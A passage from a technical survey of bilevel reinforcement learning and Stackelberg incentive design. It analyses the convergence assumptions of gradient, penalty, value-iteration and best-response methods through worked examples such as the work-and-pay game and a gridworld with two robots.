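The lower left entry determines where the money goes. The constraint pushes a payment up wherever the chosen policy collects it more often than the best response would. In the two-by-two game at x = 0.5, a chosen policy that always plays 2 collects the payment every time, while the best response never does. The payment therefore rises towards 0.7. (The printed algorithm has the gradient of the followers' total return in step 3 where it needs that of q. Taken literally, this would push payments up even for followers who already respond as planned.)

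Standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate the policy gradients from sampled trajectories. But the leader has to know each follower's rewards and transition probabilities to compute the best responses.

### What the theorem assumes

Wei and colleagues measure progress by

S(x, θ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of ‖∇f + λ∇q‖, minus q(x, θ).

The first part is small when the leader can't improve its objective without increasing the shortfall, and the second part is the shortfall itself. The theorem bounds the smallest S in the first K rounds by a constant times √ξ + √(1/(ξK)). With ξ proportional to 1/√K, the bound falls as K^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

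The followers must be independent, and their policies must be tables of either probabilities (direct parameterisation) or softmax parameters. Rewards, payments and costs must be bounded, the cost must be smooth, and q must be differentiable at every point the algorithm visits.

The proof also relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which requires the squared gradient of the followers' return to be at least κ times their shortfall, with the same κ > 0 for every x and θ. This rules out flat regions where a follower could stall short of its best response. But Wei and colleagues calculate κ from the gradient at the current policy, so it isn't a constant.

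For softmax policies no such constant exists. Suppose a follower plays an action worth 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise gets 0. Its return has slope p(1 − p) in θ and its shortfall is 1 − p, so κ can be at most p²(1 − p), which is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at p = 0.01. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved a weaker inequality for such policies, with a factor that varies with the policy. In the form given in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), this factor includes the lowest probability that the policy gives to the best action in any state. Restricting the policies to smooth, positive ones does not help. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with such policies that has a suboptimal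 stationary point. They obtain the curvature they need by penalising departures from a reference policy, and only in a region around it.

Direct parameterisation has a different problem. The theorem of Ye and colleagues covers updates without projections, and S uses ordinary gradients. S need not go to zero when a payment stays at its lower limit of zero, the same gap as in the theorem of Ma and colleagues. The proof is therefore incomplete for both kinds of policy, and the evidence that the algorithm converges comes more from the experiment.

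### Two robots in a gridworld

In that experiment, two robots move on a six-by-six grid and sometimes slip sideways. Each gets 10 for reaching the main goal, 8 for either of two lesser goals, and −5 for entering a fire. The leader wants both robots at lesser goals. It gets 10 if they are there at the same time, 8 if one arrives after the other has finished, and 2 if one arrives when the other has not yet finished. It can pay each robot in only one cell, and the cost weight is 0.1. All runs began with payments of 2 and differed only in the starting policies.

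| Starting policies | Payment to robot 1 | Payment to robot 2 | Leader's return | Leader's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses to the initial payments | 1.62 | 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Policies that are best for the leader | 3.23 | 4.36 | 9.70 | 8.94 |
| Only robot 1 likely to reach a lesser goal | 3.23 | 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The final shortfall was below 0.0003 in every run, so the constraint held almost exactly. However, the leader's objective was over 100 times higher from the second start than from the first, which a designer might think more natural. The leader gains little from moving one robot alone, so from the first start, raising either payment does little to improve the objective. The second start already has the joint behaviour the leader wants, so the algorithm only has to find payments that support it. A designer can therefore improve the result by choosing the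 starting policies, an option that a method updating only the incentive doesn't offer.

### The penalty method of Shen, Yang and Chen

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, fix the weight on the constraint in advance. For one follower, their leader solves

maximise f(x, θ) − λp(x, θ) over x and θ,

where the penalty p is zero if the policy is a best response and positive otherwise. They propose two penalties. The **value penalty** is the shortfall, V*(x) − V(θ; x). The **Bellman penalty** scores the policy one state at a time. It compares the average optimal Q-value of the chosen action probabilities, including any regularisation, with the best average possible in that state. Each choice thus counts as if the follower played optimally afterwards.

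If the designer tolerates a penalty of at most δ, these values of λ are large enough:

| Penalty | Sufficient λ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 max\|f\| / δ | 200 |
| Bellman | L / √(τδ) | 32 |

L bounds how fast the leader's objective changes with the follower's policy, and τ is the regularisation weight. The example uses max|f| = L = 1, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The guarantees in the two rows differ because δ measures a loss of return in the first and a state-by-state loss in the second.

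With such a λ, a solution of the penalised problem also solves a relaxed version of the original, in which the follower may fall short of optimal by about δ. For the value penalty, an ε-optimal solution of the penalised problem is also ε-optimal in the relaxed problem, where the permitted shortfall is at most δ + ε/λ. The same holds for local solutions, although for the value penalty this requires direct parameterisation and a different constant in λ. The proof replaces the PL inequality with gradient dominance, which means that from any suboptimal policy, moving straight towards some other policy improves the return at a rate at least proportional to the shortfall. Gradient dominance holds if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

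Relaxing the constraint can lead the leader to offer too small an incentive. In the two-by-two game with δ = 0.01, the relaxed problem lets the leader pay 0.69 and assume the follower will play action 2, which gives an objective of about 0.73. A real follower would play action 1, leaving the leader with 0.5. Regularisation limits this error. Under the Bellman penalty, the squared distance between the chosen policy and the true best response is at most δ/τ, and relaxing the problem changes the leader's best value by at most L√(δ/τ).

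#### The algorithm and its rate

In each round, the PBRL algorithm approximately solves the follower's MDP, uses the result to compute the penalty's gradient, and takes one projected step in x and θ together. The value penalty has a gradient in x if the follower's return has the same derivative in x at all of its best responses. This condition is nearly as strong as requiring a unique best response, which the constraint itself does not need. Regularisation guarantees the condition by making the best response unique.

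PBRL brings the average squared projected gradient below ε in a number of rounds proportional to λ/ε, each with about log(λ²/ε) steps on the follower's MDP. The projection removes directions blocked by the limits on x and θ. The guarantee requires regularisation and, unless the follower is myopic, that the follower can reach every state under any policy. Making δ ten times smaller takes ten times as many rounds with the value penalty and about three times as many with the Bellman penalty.

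PBRL's convergence theorem guarantees a stationary point of the penalised problem, but only local and global optima of that problem carry over to the relaxed one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a solution to the relaxed problem. According to *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026), later methods such as SLAC converge to stationary points of the original problem.

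A large λ can also trap the leader. An example is the two-by-two game with the value penalty and a cost weight of 0.25, starting with no payment and a follower that plays 1.

| λ | Best solution of the penalised problem | Where small gradient steps lead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Pay nothing and assume the follower plays 2 | To that solution |
| 0.25 to 0.57 | Pay 0.7, follower plays 2 | To that solution |
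| Above 0.57 | Pay 0.7, follower plays 2 | Nowhere |

If λ is too small, the leader plans for a policy that the real follower wouldn't play. If λ is above 0.57, the penalty for moving the follower's policy towards action 2 outweighs the leader's gain, and the gradient for the payment is zero as long as the policy never plays action 2. The sufficient value of λ for δ = 0.01 is 180, far above 0.57. A designer could start with a small λ and raise it gradually.

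#### Two followers with opposite rewards

Shen and colleagues extend the method to followers who play a zero-sum Markov game. Their penalty is the Nikaido–Isoda function, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to its best response while the other keeps its policy fixed. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Computing it requires solving two single-agent problems, so the leader never has to solve for the equilibrium. The convergence rate is the same as before.

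They tested this on random games with ten states and five actions per player, where the designer could add up to 0.2 to a player's reward. Over five games, PBRL gave the designer a higher reward than the meta-gradient method of Yang and colleagues, and both methods came close to an equilibrium. In ten random Stackelberg games with 100 states, PBRL also beat plain gradient play, and did best with the value penalty.

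### Several followers who affect one another

Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, allow k followers with general rewards but require their game to be strongly monotone, which gives it a single equilibrium. All players minimise costs. Each follower has its own constraint: given the others' equilibrium actions, its action must cost it no more than its equilibrium action would. In each round, the algorithm

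1. approximates the followers' equilibrium z by gradient steps,
2. finds actions y that minimise the leader's cost plus λ times the followers' losses from departing from z,
3. moves x against the gradient ∇ₓf(x, y) + λ Σ [ ∇ₓgᵢ(x, yᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − ∇ₓgᵢ(x, z) ], and
4. increases λ.

Here gᵢ is follower i's cost and z₋ᵢ denotes the other followers' equilibrium actions. The actions y are shifted from z toward actions the leader prefers, by a distance of order 1/λ. Multiplying the small difference in gradients by λ estimates the leader's influence without the matrix of second derivatives that a hypergradient method would need.

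Under the theorem, the leader's total gradient falls below ε after about k²ε^(−6) gradient evaluations, or slightly more, so halving ε takes at least 64 times as many. This guarantee is stronger than PBRL's because it concerns a stationary point of the leader's true objective. But the theorem assumes strong monotonicity, which generally fails when the followers are learning policies in MDPs, because a follower's return is not concave in its policy.

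The update in step 3 also has a flaw when followers interact, because it holds z₋ᵢ fixed although the others' equilibrium actions change with x too. If the leader taxes each unit pumped by the two firms that share a well, raising the tax by 1 lowers each firm's equilibrium pumping by 0.4. The update in effect uses 0.5, because it leaves out how each firm's cutback makes pumping cheaper for the other. A larger λ doesn't remove this error, and if the leader also dislikes high taxes, it will settle on the wrong tax. Niu and colleagues' definition of the constraint includes the missing terms, so the update could include them as well, but computing them requires knowing how the equilibrium responds to x. The update is correct for followers who don't affect one another.

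### Why a stationary point may be a poor incentive

Wei and colleagues give a small example with two followers, each with its own goal. The leader gets 6 if both followers go to each other's goals, 5 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The first follower will switch for a payment of 1 and the second for a payment of 2. The leader bears the cost of every payment it offers, even if no follower earns it.

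| Payments offered | Leader's objective, optimistic ties | Leader's objective, pessimistic ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | −3 |

Under optimistic tie-breaking, all four rows are stationary points and local maxima. With no payments, a small offer costs the leader money without changing the followers' behavior. With payments of 1 and 2, the leader would gain by dropping the second payment, but a small cut to it saves almost nothing and loses the second follower's cooperation. An algorithm that makes only small changes can therefore stop at any of the four points, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to reach the best one.

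Finding a stationary point at all can also be hard. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, construct a problem in which the follower's cost is strictly convex and the leader's true objective is (x + 1)²/2. Even so, a broad class of first-order methods stays at its starting point for any chosen number of rounds, if the follower has enough variables. The follower's cost links its variables in a chain, so each gradient evaluation lets the method change at most one more variable, and the leader's cost depends only on variables in the far half of the chain. Chen and colleagues also show that, under the PL inequality, a first-order method reaches a gradient of size ε in about 1/ε² steps.

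### If followers break ties the other way

The last column of the table shows the danger of optimistic tie-breaking. In each of the last three rows, a follower who receives exactly its minimum payment may stay with its own goal, and the leader then incurs the cost without the benefit. Ties like these are typical of the method because payments are costly and the leader lowers each one until the follower is almost indifferent.

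As in the two-by-two game, the leader can break the tie at little cost by paying slightly more. An offer of 1.01 to the first follower gives the leader 3.99. The same margin protects against the small shortfalls that the algorithms leave. But it works only if the leader can pay specifically for the behaviour it wants. In the gridworld, a payment in one cell can't favour one of two routes that bring a robot there equally often and equally soon, even if the leader prefers one of them. For the second start, Wei and colleagues' maps of the robots' optimal policies show the robots moving towards the leader's preferred goals under the final payments. However, that run used one set of optimal policies, and others might suit the leader less.

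A designer who can't rely on a margin has to solve the pessimistic problem, maximising over x the lowest value of f among the followers' best responses. The constraint alone is no longer enough, because x is chosen to maximise f while θ is chosen to minimise it. Wei and colleagues leave this case to future work. *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) covers both the optimistic and pessimistic conventions for followers with several solutions, using a method that needs only values of the leader's objective. The method finds approximate stationary points but assumes the PL inequality, which softmax policies don't satisfy.

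## Value iteration: when it converges and to what

For a single agent in an MDP, value iteration converges to the optimal policy from any starting guess, a guarantee that the gradient and penalty methods lack. Extending it to a leader and a follower requires only a small change to the update, but the extended version may never converge. If it does, the leader may get a lower return than it could have by committing to a policy.

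### The updates for leader and follower

In the version that Jeong and Lee analyse, each player has a Q-function, Q_L(s, a, b) or Q_F(s, a, b), where a is the leader's action and b the follower's. The current estimates determine what the players would do in each state:

b(s, a) = the b that maximises Q_F(s, a, b),

a*(s) = the a that maximises Q_L(s, a, b(s, a)).

Write b*(s) for b(s, a*(s)), the follower's response to the leader's chosen action. Both estimates then change according to

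new Q_L(s, a, b) = r_L(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) Q_L(s′, a*(s′), b*(s′)),

new Q_F(s, a, b) = r_F(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) Q_F(s′, a*(s′), b*(s′)).

Each round of value iteration solves a one-shot Stackelberg game in every state, with the current Q-values as payoffs. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea but lets the leader randomise, and the follower sees only the probabilities.

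### Why the updates can cycle

In ordinary value iteration, errors shrink by a factor of γ each round because taking a maximum never enlarges them. If two estimates differ by at most δ everywhere, their maxima also differ by at most δ.

This argument fails for the leader, because the follower's action maximises Q_F and not Q_L. Suppose the follower's two actions are worth 1.00 and 1.01 to it, and 5 and 0 to the leader. The follower picks the second, so the leader gets 0. If an error of 0.02 raises the follower's estimate for the first action to 1.02, the follower switches and the leader's value jumps from 0 to 5.

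A small game shows how such jumps can repeat forever. A leader and a follower share a tool, and whoever holds it can keep it for another step or pass it to the other. The holder earns 1 for each step they keep the tool. The leader also gets 4 each time the follower keeps it, and the follower gets 4 each time the leader passes it. With γ = 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero, the updates go as follows.

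| Round | Leader, if holding | Follower, if holding | Leader's value, leader holding | Leader's value, follower holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Keeps | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | Passes | Keeps | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | Passes | Passes | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Keeps | Passes | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Keeps | Keeps | 2.25 | 4.75 |

The choices then repeat every four rounds. A better starting guess wouldn't help, because no pair of choices is stable. If the follower keeps the tool, the leader wants to pass it. If the leader does, the follower does better to pass it back and collect another 4 later. The leader then prefers to keep it, and once the leader does, so does the follower. Jeong and Lee cite a 2005 paper by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman on cycles of this kind.

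Yet the leader can do better by committing to pass the tool on with probability 2/3 at each step, which makes the follower just willing to keep it. The leader's value when it starts with the tool is then 3.6, compared with 2 if it always keeps the tool. Value iteration can't find this mixture even if the leader may randomise, because the follower has no move while the leader holds the tool, and so mixing there never looks better than the best single action.

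### The work-and-pay example

Value iteration can also converge quickly to a poor answer. Suppose a follower can work in step 1, which lowers its payoff by 1 and raises the leader's by 3. In step 2, the leader can pay the follower 2. The state records whether the follower worked, and there is no discounting.

In the state "worked", paying would lower the leader's payoff by 2, so the first round of updates selects not paying. In the next round, the follower stays idle because working would lower its payoff by 1 and earn no payment. The updates have then converged, and both players get 0. If the leader instead commits to paying after work, the follower works and both get 1. If the leader can commit to a probability, it gets 2 by paying half the time, which is just enough to make the follower willing to work.

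| Leader's rule after work | Follower | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay (value iteration) | Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Always pay | Works | 1 | 1 |
| Pay with probability ½ | Works (tie) | 2 | 0 |

If value iteration has a fixed point, it is a stagewise equilibrium, in which the leader chooses afresh at each state, regardless of earlier promises. A leader who promises to pay the follower for work benefits when the follower works in expectation of the payment. Once the work is done, paying is a pure loss to the leader. Value iteration works backwards and selects the best action in each state as if the game began there, so it leaves out this earlier benefit.

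*Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) proves that at a fixed point, the leader's policy is optimal against a follower that responds to what the leader does in the current state but keeps the fixed point's values for all later states, even if the leader changes its policy there. In the example, this follower values the state "worked" at 0, so a leader that considers paying expects the follower to stay idle anyway.

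The follower's response to the fixed-point policy is still a best response, so the leader can obtain its value at the fixed point, though a higher value may be possible.

Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, prove that re-optimising the leader's rule at a single step can destroy an equilibrium even when the calculation uses the correct long-term values. Their example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot. Backward induction ends the game immediately, giving the leader 1 and the follower 0, when they could have had 2 and 4.

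### No single policy for every starting state

In an MDP, one policy is best from every state, and value iteration finds it. Bucarey and colleagues define a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium similarly, requiring the leader's policy to depend only on the current state and to be best from every state when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. They show by counterexample that such an equilibrium need not exist.

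Kudo and Akimoto describe a game of this kind. A follower is in one of two rooms, and the leader is either lenient or harsh. Under a lenient leader, the follower can stay, which gives the leader 1, or move to the other room and collect a reward of, say, 1. A harsh leader sends the follower to the other room and fines it, say, 2. With γ = 0.9, a leader who starts with the follower in room 1 should be lenient there and harsh in room 2. The follower then stays in room 1, because staying is worth 0 to it and moving is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The leader's value is 10 from room 1 but 9 from room 2. The reverse policy gives 9 and 10, and no policy gives 10 from both.

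A designer who knows where the game starts can choose the policy that suits that state. Value iteration doesn't use a starting state, and in this game nothing in it preserves the leader's threat to be harsh in room 2. The follower leaves room 2 whether the leader is harsh or lenient, so the leader is indifferent between the two there. If the algorithm breaks the tie towards leniency, the follower is no longer deterred from entering room 2 and moves back and forth collecting rewards, and the leader's value falls to 0. Kudo and Akimoto also cite computations in which value iteration failed to converge for this game.

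Kudo and Akimoto's method, a form of policy iteration, recomputes the follower's best response to the whole of each new policy. It accepts a new policy only if a one-step test shows no loss to the leader in any state. The leader's values therefore never fall, and they converge. The limit may still be Pareto dominated, meaning that another policy is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Kudo and Akimoto prove Pareto optimality only for a leader with a discount factor of 0.

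Even Pareto optimality can be a weak guarantee for incentive design. In the work-and-pay example, never paying is Pareto optimal because any chance of payment makes the state "worked" worse for the leader. Policy iteration that starts from never paying stays there, and the leader gets nothing. If it starts from always paying, it lowers the payment probability to ½, which is the best commitment, and stops. In the gridworld of Wei and colleagues, whether the leader gets anything also depends on the starting point.

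### Commitments that depend on the past

The leader in the work-and-pay example needs no memory, because the state records the work. If the state didn't record it, a leader whose policy depended only on the state could pay either always or never, and the follower would stay idle in both cases. A leader that remembered whether the follower had worked could still pay only for work.

Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, give a counterexample, due to Conitzer, in which this loss is unbounded. In the first state, the follower can take a tiny gain ε that reduces the leader's payoff by M. In the second, the leader can fine the follower M. The game moves from the first state to the second whatever the players do. A leader with memory can threaten to fine the follower only if it took the gain, so the follower refrains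 and the leader loses nothing. A leader without memory can't make the fine depend on the follower's earlier choice, so the follower takes ε and the leader loses M, which can be arbitrarily large.

The example refutes a theorem in the first version of *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*. The abstract on the publisher's page still contains the original claim that state-dependent policies suffice, so readers should use the corrected version.

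*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) proves that finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard, whether the leader's policy depends only on the state, on a fixed number of past steps, or on the full history. The proof for the full-history case encodes the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The follower first chooses between a safe exit and a random draw of one item. For each item, the leader commits to whether it will take it, which gains the leader the item's value and costs the follower its weight. The follower chooses the draw only if the total weight of the items the leader would take is within the limit. The leader therefore can't decide about one item without considering all the others, because every decision affects the same earlier choice by the follower.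 Stage-by-stage updates are fast because they ignore this link.

Letchford and colleagues also show that a leader can gain by sending signals. In their example, the follower can end the game, taking 1 and leaving the leader with 0, or continue to a second stage. There, one pair of matching actions gives the leader 2 and the follower almost nothing, and the other gives the leader 0 and the follower 2. If the leader randomises about equally between its two actions and announces the result once the follower reaches the second stage, the follower expects slightly more than 1 and so continues. The leader then gets about 1, whereas without the announcement it gets 0 from every commitment. Such signals don't help the leader in a one-shot game with one follower. When strategies can use signals and unlimited memory, Letchford and colleagues can approximate the best commitment with a modified algorithm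 for correlated equilibria.

### Keeping promises inside the recursion

Value iteration loses the leader's promise because the state doesn't contain it. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) adds the promise to the state. The leader's value function becomes v(x, w), the most the leader can get from state x if the follower must receive exactly w from then on. In the work-and-pay example, a promise of w costs the leader w in the state "worked". The follower works if w is at least 1, so the leader chooses w = 1 and gets 3 − 1 = 2, the value of the best commitment. This method gives every state an extra continuous variable, and the recursion must track which promises the leader can keep.

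Dibangoye and colleagues keep track of the follower's options instead. Their recursion works on "credible sets", which list every situation that could have arisen under the leader's rules so far, one for each way the follower might have behaved, along with both players' rewards up to that point. After step 1 of the work-and-pay example, the set contains "worked", with 3 for the leader and −1 for the follower, and "idle", with 0 for each. The algorithm picks an entry only after the leader's policy is complete. It picks the one with the highest total reward for the follower and credits the leader with its own total in that entry. If the leader always pays for work, the totals for "worked" become 1 for each player, so the algorithm picks that entry and the leader gets 1. If the leader never pays, the algorithm picks "idle" and the leader gets 0.

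Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the leader's problem can be converted without loss into an MDP whose states are credible sets. These sets grow quickly, so the algorithm has to discard entries that other entries make irrelevant. It stops at a finite horizon, and 44 steps are enough for an error of 0.1 when rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9. The same researchers also prove that even finding the best memoryless deterministic policy is NP-hard, so the method's speed on their benchmarks doesn't extend to all games.

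### When value iteration finds the best commitment

The stagewise solution falls short of the best commitment because the follower cares about its future. A myopic follower wouldn't work in step 1 for a payment promised for step 2, so the leader loses nothing by making no promises.

Value iteration also converges when the follower is myopic. The follower's best responses depend on its immediate rewards and the leader's current strategy, but not on any estimate that changes between rounds. The leader therefore faces an ordinary MDP in which it picks its strategy in each state and the follower's reaction is part of the environment. By the usual contraction argument, the leader's error shrinks by a factor of γ in each round. This also holds under optimistic tie-breaking, because the leader's favourite response to a given strategy is always chosen from the same set of best responses.

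A farsighted follower behaves in the same way if only the leader's actions affect the next state and the leader's policy depends only on the state. The follower's current action then can't change its later rewards, so it may as well maximise its immediate reward. The second condition is needed because, in Conitzer's counterexample, neither player controls the transitions, yet the follower still has reason to care about the future if the leader remembers its actions.

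Bucarey and colleagues combine these two cases in a class they call games with myopic follower strategy. They prove that value iteration converges to a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium in this class. In the published version of their paper, they report that the two solutions also coincide in team games, where both players have the same rewards. The leader and follower then act as one agent, so a good plan does not require the leader to commit to a policy in advance.

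Value iteration converges in zero-sum games for a different reason. The follower may still switch actions abruptly, but at the switch both actions give it the same value. Because the players' rewards are opposite, both actions also give the leader the same value, so the leader's value doesn't jump. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that the update is a contraction with factor γ and that value iteration converges to a unique value.

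| Game | Does value iteration converge? | Is the limit the best commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic follower | Yes | Yes |
| Only the leader affects transitions | Yes | Yes, among policies that use only the state |
| Same rewards and discount factor | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-sum | Yes | Yes |
| No state ever recurs | Yes, in finitely many rounds | Not always (work and pay) |
| Any other game | Not always | Not always |

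These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bucarey and colleagues give an example outside the myopic class in which the fixed point is also the equilibrium. In a second family of games, the equilibrium may not exist, the fixed point may not exist, or both may exist but differ, depending on the game's parameters. In a third example, a fixed point exists but value iteration may not reach it.

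Much incentive design falls in the last row of the table, because the followers plan ahead and influence the state, and the designer's goals only partly conflict with theirs. A designer can sometimes move the problem into a better row by paying immediately. In the work-and-pay example, suppose the leader announces the payment for step 1 before the follower decides, and the payment follows automatically. The promise is then made and kept in a single state, so value iteration finds the best payment, which is 1. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) uses contracts of this kind. A principal pays an agent in an MDP according to the observable outcomes of its actions, and the algorithm alternates between improving the two players' policies. Ivanov and colleagues prove that it converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player would want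 to change its plan at any later point. The principal can commit within a step but can't promise a generous contract tomorrow as a reward for effort today.

### Learning with myopic followers

The results so far assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, study a leader with several myopic followers when the transition probabilities are unknown. In their example, an established firm faces new entrants that care only about immediate profit because they are unsure whether the firm will still exist later.

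The players go through K episodes of H steps each. The probability of each next state is linear in a list of d known features φ(s, a, b), where b now contains the actions of all the followers. If the features simply mark each combination of state and actions, this covers any finite game. Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step:

1. It fits a linear regression that predicts the leader's value at the next step from the features, using all earlier episodes.
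2. It adds a bonus, β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past data. The bonus is large for combinations of actions that the players have rarely tried.
3. It adds the leader's known immediate reward to get an optimistic Q-function.
4. In each state, it solves a one-shot game in which the leader's payoff is this Q-function and the followers' payoffs are their immediate rewards.

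All players then follow the resulting policies for one episode. Optimism makes the leader try options that might be good, and if they turn out to be poor, the new data reduce the bonus. Step 4 rounds the Q-function slightly so that the proof has to consider only a finite number of Q-functions. The standard proof for a single agent doesn't apply here because the solution of the one-shot game may be random and can change abruptly when the game's payoffs change.

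The measure of success is regret, the sum over episodes of the difference between the leader's equilibrium value and the value it actually got. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret is of order

H² √(d³K),

apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore falls as 1/√K, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on K, and the bound exceeds the best known lower bound by a factor of only √(dH).

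But d can be very large. In a game with ten states and two actions per player, giving each combination of state and actions its own feature takes 40 features with one follower and 640 with five. If H = 10 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss in an episode can't exceed 20. Without constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 20 after about 1.6 million episodes with one follower and about 6.6 billion with five. Actual learning may be much faster, and good features can keep d small, but a designer with many followers can't rely on the bound alone.

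#### Learning from existing data

A designer may have records of past behaviour but no chance to experiment. For this case, the algorithm subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. A policy that looks good only because the records contain few examples of it then scores badly. The leader's loss is at most

3β Σ E[ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) ],

where the sum runs over the H steps and the expectation is over what happens when everyone follows the equilibrium. The records therefore need to cover the equilibrium behaviour well, but they needn't cover anything else. If they do, the loss is of order H² √(d³/K) with K recorded episodes. The difficulty for incentive design is that a new incentive is supposed to produce behaviour that hasn't occurred before, so the records may be thinnest exactly where the bound needs them.

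#### What the leader must know

The main theorems assume that the learner knows every player's rewards. With myopic followers, the learner can therefore compute their best responses exactly and only has to learn how the state changes. Noisy estimates of the followers' rewards would bring back the problem of near-ties that Bai and colleagues identified. For unknown rewards, Zhong and colleagues add an exploration phase that estimates them first. The result is an approximate equilibrium only if values under the estimated rewards are close to those under the true rewards.

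Step 4 can be solved by linear programming when there is one follower. With two or more followers, the one-shot game is hard to solve, so the theorems assume an oracle that returns the solution. They bound the number of episodes but do not bound the computing time. The algorithm also controls the followers during learning and has them play their computed responses. This is reasonable in a simulator, but real entrants would have to work out those responses themselves.

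### Testing Jeong and Lee's error bound

Jeong and Lee don't require a myopic follower. Their bound on the error in the leader's Q-function after k rounds,

6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ),

applies to general rewards, but its usefulness depends on ε, the most that either player's Q-value can drop when the other departs from its chosen action.

Jeong and Lee test the bound on the two-by-two game with γ = 0.8. The leader plays 2 and the follower plays 1, which gives the follower 0.8 per step. If the leader played 1 instead, the follower would get 0.3 in that step. So ε must be at least 0.5, and the second term is at least 3 × 0.5/0.2 = 7.5. No Q-value in this game can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 5. A leader that starts with all estimates at zero has an initial error of 2.9, so the bound never guarantees an improvement on the initial guess.

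| Round | Actual error from a zero start | Bound with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 0.00004 | 7.5 |

The actual error vanishes because the game has only one state. Future value is the same whatever the players do, so the first update already ranks the actions correctly and later updates only apply ordinary discounting. The experiment confirms that the error stays below the bound, but it can't test the case where the theorem matters, when future value changes the follower's response.

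Using a separate ε for each player would remove part of the looseness, because the proof for the leader's Q-function uses only the limit on the drop in the leader's own value. In this game that limit can be zero once the choices have settled, since the leader would gain if the follower switched to action 2. The leader's bound would then fall to zero along with the error.

That repair won't help much with incentives. A leader offers an incentive because the follower's cooperation is valuable, so the leader's payoff usually falls if the follower does something else. The leader's ε is then at least as large as that loss. Jeong and Lee show that a large enough ε always exists, since 2/(1 − γ) is sufficient in any game. With γ = 0.8, this value is 10 and the second term becomes 150.

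The theorem also measures the distance to a fixed point, so it assumes that one exists. The game with the shared tool has no fixed point. In the work-and-pay example, the updates reach a fixed point exactly, but nobody works in that outcome.

### Alternating best responses

He, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games*, look for a contraction in the policies instead of the values. The follower computes its best response to the leader's policy, the leader computes its best response to the follower's, and they repeat this until neither policy changes. Suppose that each best response is unique, that the follower's changes by at most d_F times any change in the leader's policy, and that the leader's changes by at most d_L times any change in the follower's policy. If d_L · d_F < 1, each cycle shrinks the distance between any two leader policies, so the process converges to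 a unique fixed point from any starting policy.

These conditions are very restrictive in a finite MDP without regularisation. A unique best response there is deterministic, so it can change only by jumping from one deterministic policy to another. If jumps are ruled out, the best response can't change at all, and the theorem covers only followers whose behaviour the leader can't influence.

He and colleagues therefore use softmax policies, rounded to a finite grid of spacing ε, and prove a bound on the remaining error. With two actions per player and d_L = d_F = 0.5, the leader's action probabilities end up within a total of 11ε of the fixed point. At ε = 0.01 this takes four rounds. The theorem still requires the assumptions about the exact best responses. Adding an entropy bonus removes the need for them by making the responses smooth, but the bonus may have to be large to bring the product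 d_L · d_F below 1.

The fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, which isn't what a leader wants. The leader treats the follower's policy as given when it updates, so at the fixed point each player is responding to the other. He and colleagues' definition of a stationary Stackelberg equilibrium requires no more than this. In the quadratic incentive problem, the leader's best response to any fixed effort is to offer nothing, so d_L = 0 and the convergence condition is easily satisfied. The process converges in a single cycle to zero incentive, which is also where the direct gradient leads.

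He and colleagues extend the method to a mean-field population of followers. The extension requires the population's behaviour to stabilise under a fixed leader policy, and the leader and the population to react weakly enough to each other.

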